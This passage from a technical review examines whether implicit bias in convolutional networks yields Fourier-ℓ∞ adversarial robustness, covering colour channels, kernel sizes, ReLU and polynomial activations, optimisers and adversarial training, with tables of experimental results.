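| (1, 1, 0) | 2.83 | 2 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Under the separate limits, the network appears 10% less robust than the best linear classifier, even though it has minimised its penalty exactly. In general, a network with the largest joint margin can have a separate margin up to 42% smaller than the best possible, because the two dual norms differ by a factor between 1 and √3.

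The Fourier-ℓ∞ attack needs only a small change. Each step would scale the gradient's three coefficients at each frequency to a combined length of ε, and the projection would shrink the perturbation's three coefficients to that length whenever they exceed it. At ε = 8/255, the largest possible ℓ2 norm of the perturbation would fall from 1.74 to 1.00, so results from the original and modified attacks at the same ε would not be directly comparable.

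The correction may matter little for ranking networks. If a classifier gives all three channels equal weight at each frequency, its two margins differ by a factor of √3. The trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that Jagadeesan and colleagues plot are somewhat similar across channels, but the differences seem to grow with kernel size.

Colour also affects the comparison with fully connected networks. On single-channel images, a two-layer network with a one-pixel kernel has the same ℓ2 bias as a fully connected network. With several channels, its penalty is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the pixels-by-channels weight matrix. This penalty favours the same spatial pattern in every channel. The matching attack limits the perturbation's largest singular value instead of its ℓ2 norm.

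Having ten classes also weakens the prediction. The distance to the boundary between two classes depends on the difference between their end-to-end weights, but the sum of squared layer weights depends on all ten sets of weights together. Minimising this sum therefore doesn't generally maximise the smallest distance between an image and a boundary. The exact corollary holds only for two classes, even in a two-layer linear network.

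### Kernels and channels in trained networks

Jagadeesan and colleagues tested whether gradient descent behaves as their penalty suggests. They trained two-layer networks to distinguish zeros from ones on 128 MNIST images, with small initial weights, until the loss reached 10⁻⁶. They then scaled the weights so that the nearest training image had a score of 1, and summed the squares of the scaled weights. The table gives means over ten runs for the linear networks and medians over five runs for the ReLU networks, which had no bias terms.

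| Network | 1×1 | 3×3 | 8×8 | 16×16 | 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 filter | 10.28 | 4.50 | 3.32 | 3.15 | 2.84 |
| Linear, 8 filters | 10.28 | 4.50 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.72 |
| ReLU, 1 filter | 11.41 | 5.16 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 3.52 |
| ReLU, 8 filters | 11.42 | 5.16 | 3.97 | 3.74 | 3.50 |

The number of filters hardly matters, as the theory predicts for linear networks, while kernel size matters a great deal. ReLU networks show the same pattern, with or without bias terms. This is evidence that one property of the linear theory still holds with an activation function. It doesn't show that the ReLU networks minimise the same penalty on their gradients. Jagadeesan and colleagues also ran no attacks.

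They used medians for the ReLU networks because some runs ended far from the rest. In one case, four runs gave 11.4 and the fifth gave 109.5. They suspect that the fifth run reached a stationary point that was not a minimum. The same possibility weakens the theory for deep linear networks.

On CIFAR-10, they trained linear networks to distinguish cars from dogs. (The paper gives the number of training images as 512 in one place and 256 in another.) With a 3×3 kernel, the sum was 215 for one filter but about 183 for two, three, four or eight. For one-channel images, a single filter would have been enough. Replacing circular padding with zero padding, which standard networks use, raised the sum for three filters by 5% with 3×3 kernels and by 25% with 20×20 kernels. By this measure, zero padding departs only slightly from the theory when kernels are small.

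This experiment also compares a trained linear network with the exact optimum on real images, which is close to the control that the synthetic data lacked. With full-width kernels on CIFAR-10, the smallest possible penalty was 82.85, while gradient descent reached 114.85. The trained network therefore had about 72% of the largest possible margin against the attack that limits the channels together.

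On MNIST, the trained one-filter network with full-width kernels reached 2.84 against an optimum of 2.10, which gives it about 74% of the largest possible margin. With one-pixel kernels, the trained network reached 91%. The paper attaches the two MNIST optima to the wrong kernel sizes, since as printed the trained full-width network would beat the optimum. Slow convergence can thus leave a full-width linear network about a quarter short of the largest margin on images, a larger shortfall than for the one-pixel network, which has the ℓ2 bias.

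In plots, the end-to-end weights appear sparser in frequency as the kernels widen from one pixel to 3×3 to full width. The earlier CIFAR-10 spectra instead showed denser weights for small kernels than for fully connected networks. The linear networks behind those spectra almost certainly could not fit their training sets, whereas the networks in these plots could. This difference may explain the disagreement, but Jagadeesan and colleagues give no numerical measure of sparsity that would allow a direct comparison.

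### Activation functions and the locally linear lemma

A nonlinear network has no single set of end-to-end weights, but it may be nearly linear around each training image. The lemma by Faghri and colleagues mentioned earlier requires it to be exactly linear within some distance ξ of every training image. An image with label y and score φ(x) then withstands every perturbation smaller than the quotient

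yφ(x) / ‖∇φ(x)‖∗,

as long as this value is below ξ.

A ReLU network is linear in a region around almost every image, but the radius of that region may be much smaller than the quotient. Suppose the score is 1 at an image and falls by 0.1 per unit of distance in the worst direction, so the quotient is 10. If a hidden unit changes state at distance 1 and the score starts falling by 5 per unit, it reaches zero at distance 1.18. The quotient then overestimates the margin by a factor of more than eight.

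Faghri and colleagues connect this failure to gradient masking, in which a network has almost no gradient near the data but changes sharply farther out. A smooth network still has a weaker guarantee. If the gradient's dual norm can change by at most β per unit of distance, the image stays correctly classified under any perturbation of size up to ε whenever yφ(x) exceeds ε‖∇φ(x)‖∗ + βε²/2. This guarantee is useful only if β is small over the whole distance ε.

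Even if the quotient were accurate, training might not maximise it. The available theorems for ReLU networks concern the normalised margin, which has no simple relation to distances in the input. Faghri and colleagues cite work that extends the link between weak penalties and large margins to fully connected ReLU networks, but they say gaps remain before it could guarantee robustness.

### When training misses a robust ReLU network

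*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) builds on a 2023 result by Frei and colleagues about data in K clusters, with several clusters in each of two classes. If the cluster centres are nearly orthogonal, gradient descent with infinitely small steps leads a two-layer ReLU network from any initial weights to a classifier that generalises well but is vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations, even though a much more robust ReLU network exists.

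Min and Vidal attribute the weakness to what the hidden units learn. They assume that the data lie around K orthogonal centres of length 1, with a little noise. In their account, a ReLU network's units align with the average direction of each class, so the network compares the total strength of all positive centres with that of all negative ones. An attacker can produce a tie by changing each centre's strength by 1/K, a change with an ℓ2 norm of only 1/√K.

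They replace ReLU with a polynomial version that, for inputs of length 1, multiplies each unit's output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights, so a unit responds much less to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. With a power of p = 3, they expect units to align with individual centres. An attacker would then have to move an input halfway to a centre of the other class, a distance of √2/2, which is the largest possible margin for orthogonal centres of length 1.

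Min and Vidal prove these margins for the two idealised classifiers but only conjecture that training reaches those classifiers. For a simplified dataset and the early phase of training, they prove that ReLU units close to the class average stay close, whereas with p = 3 or more, a unit outside a small neighbourhood of the average can't enter it. Their experiments support the conjecture. With 1,000 input dimensions, ten clusters and 2,000 hidden units, trained networks were close to the predicted classifiers, and the polynomial network was much more robust to ℓ2 attacks.

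Neither result concerns Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks, but the example extends to them if each centre is a wave of a different frequency. In this version, six waves belong to the positive class and four to the negative class, as in the experiment. The Fourier-ℓ∞ margins below are fractions of the strength of one wave's coefficients.

| Classifier | ℓ2 margin | Fourier-ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units on the class averages | 0.32 | 0.10 |
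| One polynomial unit per wave, p = 3 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| One ReLU unit per wave, active above half strength | 0.50 | 0.50 |

No linear classifier has a Fourier-ℓ∞ margin above 0.10 on these data. A two-layer linear convolutional network would reach this value in the limit, but it is only a fifth of the margin of a simple ReLU network. For the optimality claim to hold for nonlinear networks, training would have to find the classifier in the last row. If Min and Vidal's conjecture is right, a fully connected ReLU network with small initial weights would instead learn the one in the first row. It is unknown whether a convolutional ReLU network would do better.

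Min and Vidal also tested fully connected networks on real data. They trained networks with 500 hidden units to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, using ordinary initial weights and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks increased with p, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The units didn't learn individual digits, so the cluster explanation doesn't fully account for the gain. A network that classified objects from the features of a pretrained ResNet-152 also became more robust as p increased.

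These results show that activation functions can change a network's robustness without adversarial training. Tests on ReLU networks alone therefore can't establish whether the theory's predictions hold for other nonlinear networks.

### Optimisers other than gradient descent

The Fourier-ℓ1 penalty depends on gradient descent as well as on convolution. Gradient descent favours a small ℓ2 norm of the layer weights. This norm is the same in pixels and in frequencies, so the problem separates into one small problem per frequency. In a linear model, sign gradient descent instead favours keeping the largest weight small, and the size of the largest weight differs between pixels and frequencies.

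Suppose sign descent on a two-layer convolutional network is biased towards minimising the largest layer weight. Consider a single training point, (8, −2, −2, 8), with label +1. Its brightness coefficient is 6, and its wave coefficients, at frequencies 1 and 3, have magnitude 7.07. Gradient descent leads to the weights (1, −1, −1, 1), which use only the wave and have the largest possible Fourier-ℓ∞ margin, 7.07. Sign descent would instead lead to (1, 1, 1, 1), with a margin of 6, so the same architecture would lose its Fourier-ℓ∞ guarantee.

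Faghri and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 networks using gradient descent with momentum, which moves along an average of recent gradients and so is closer to the theory's optimiser than sign descent is. Adam scales each weight's step separately, so its behaviour depends on the pixel coordinates and there is less reason to expect a Fourier-ℓ1 bias.

Adversarial training can override an optimiser's implicit bias. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for linear models and separable data, training on worst-case perturbations of size ε leads to the separator with the smallest combination of two norms, the one the optimiser implicitly minimises and the dual of the attack norm. The dual norm gains weight as ε increases, and at the largest ε for which a linear classifier can still fit every perturbed point, the choice of optimiser no longer affects the result. If this carries over to the Fourier-ℓ∞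 norm, adversarial training in that norm would reduce the difference between convolutional and fully connected linear networks, so experiments on the claim about architecture should compare networks trained without adversarial perturbations.

Tsilivis and colleagues also compared gradient descent and sign descent on nonlinear networks under spatial ℓ∞ attacks. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer to distinguish twos from sevens in subsets of MNIST. Without perturbations, the optimiser made little difference to test accuracy. With adversarial training at ε = 0.2, robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher with sign descent than with gradient descent, averaged over three runs, although both methods reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set.

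For convolutional networks with bias terms, trained on all ten digits, the order was reversed and gradient descent generalised better. Its advantage grew with larger perturbations and fewer training images. Tsilivis and colleagues had no theory of the implicit bias for these networks, so they could not predict which method would win. The optimiser's effect evidently depends on the architecture, so results from fully connected networks do not reliably predict those from convolutional ones.

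### Assumptions and the experiments that test them

In the table's last column, an experiment counts as isolating an assumption only if it changes that assumption and leaves the rest of the network nearly the same.

| Assumption | Typical convolutional network | Expected effect | Has an experiment isolated it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Many layers, often with skip connections | No Fourier-ℓ∞ guarantee; the margin may fall | For frequency spectra, not for Fourier-ℓ∞ margins |
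| One input channel | Three colour channels | The matching attack limits the channels together | No |
| Full-width kernels | Mostly 3×3 kernels | A bias closer to the ℓ2 norm | For weight norms and spectra, not for Fourier-ℓ∞ margins |
| Circular padding | Zero padding | A small change when kernels are small | For weight norms in linear networks |
| Unrestricted final layer | Global average pooling | Partial shift invariance, which can reduce ℓ2 margins | For spatial attacks on MNIST |
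| No activation function | ReLU or similar | Duality fails; the best linear margin may be far below the best nonlinear one | For weight norms; not for Fourier-ℓ∞ margins |
| Two classes | Ten or more classes | A small penalty no longer implies the largest margin | No |
| Gradient descent | Momentum or Adam | A different penalty, possibly unrelated to frequency | For spatial ℓ∞ attacks, comparing gradient and sign descent |
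| Unlimited training | Tens or hundreds of epochs | A margin below the limit | For linear networks, and for ℓ2 robustness of one MNIST network |
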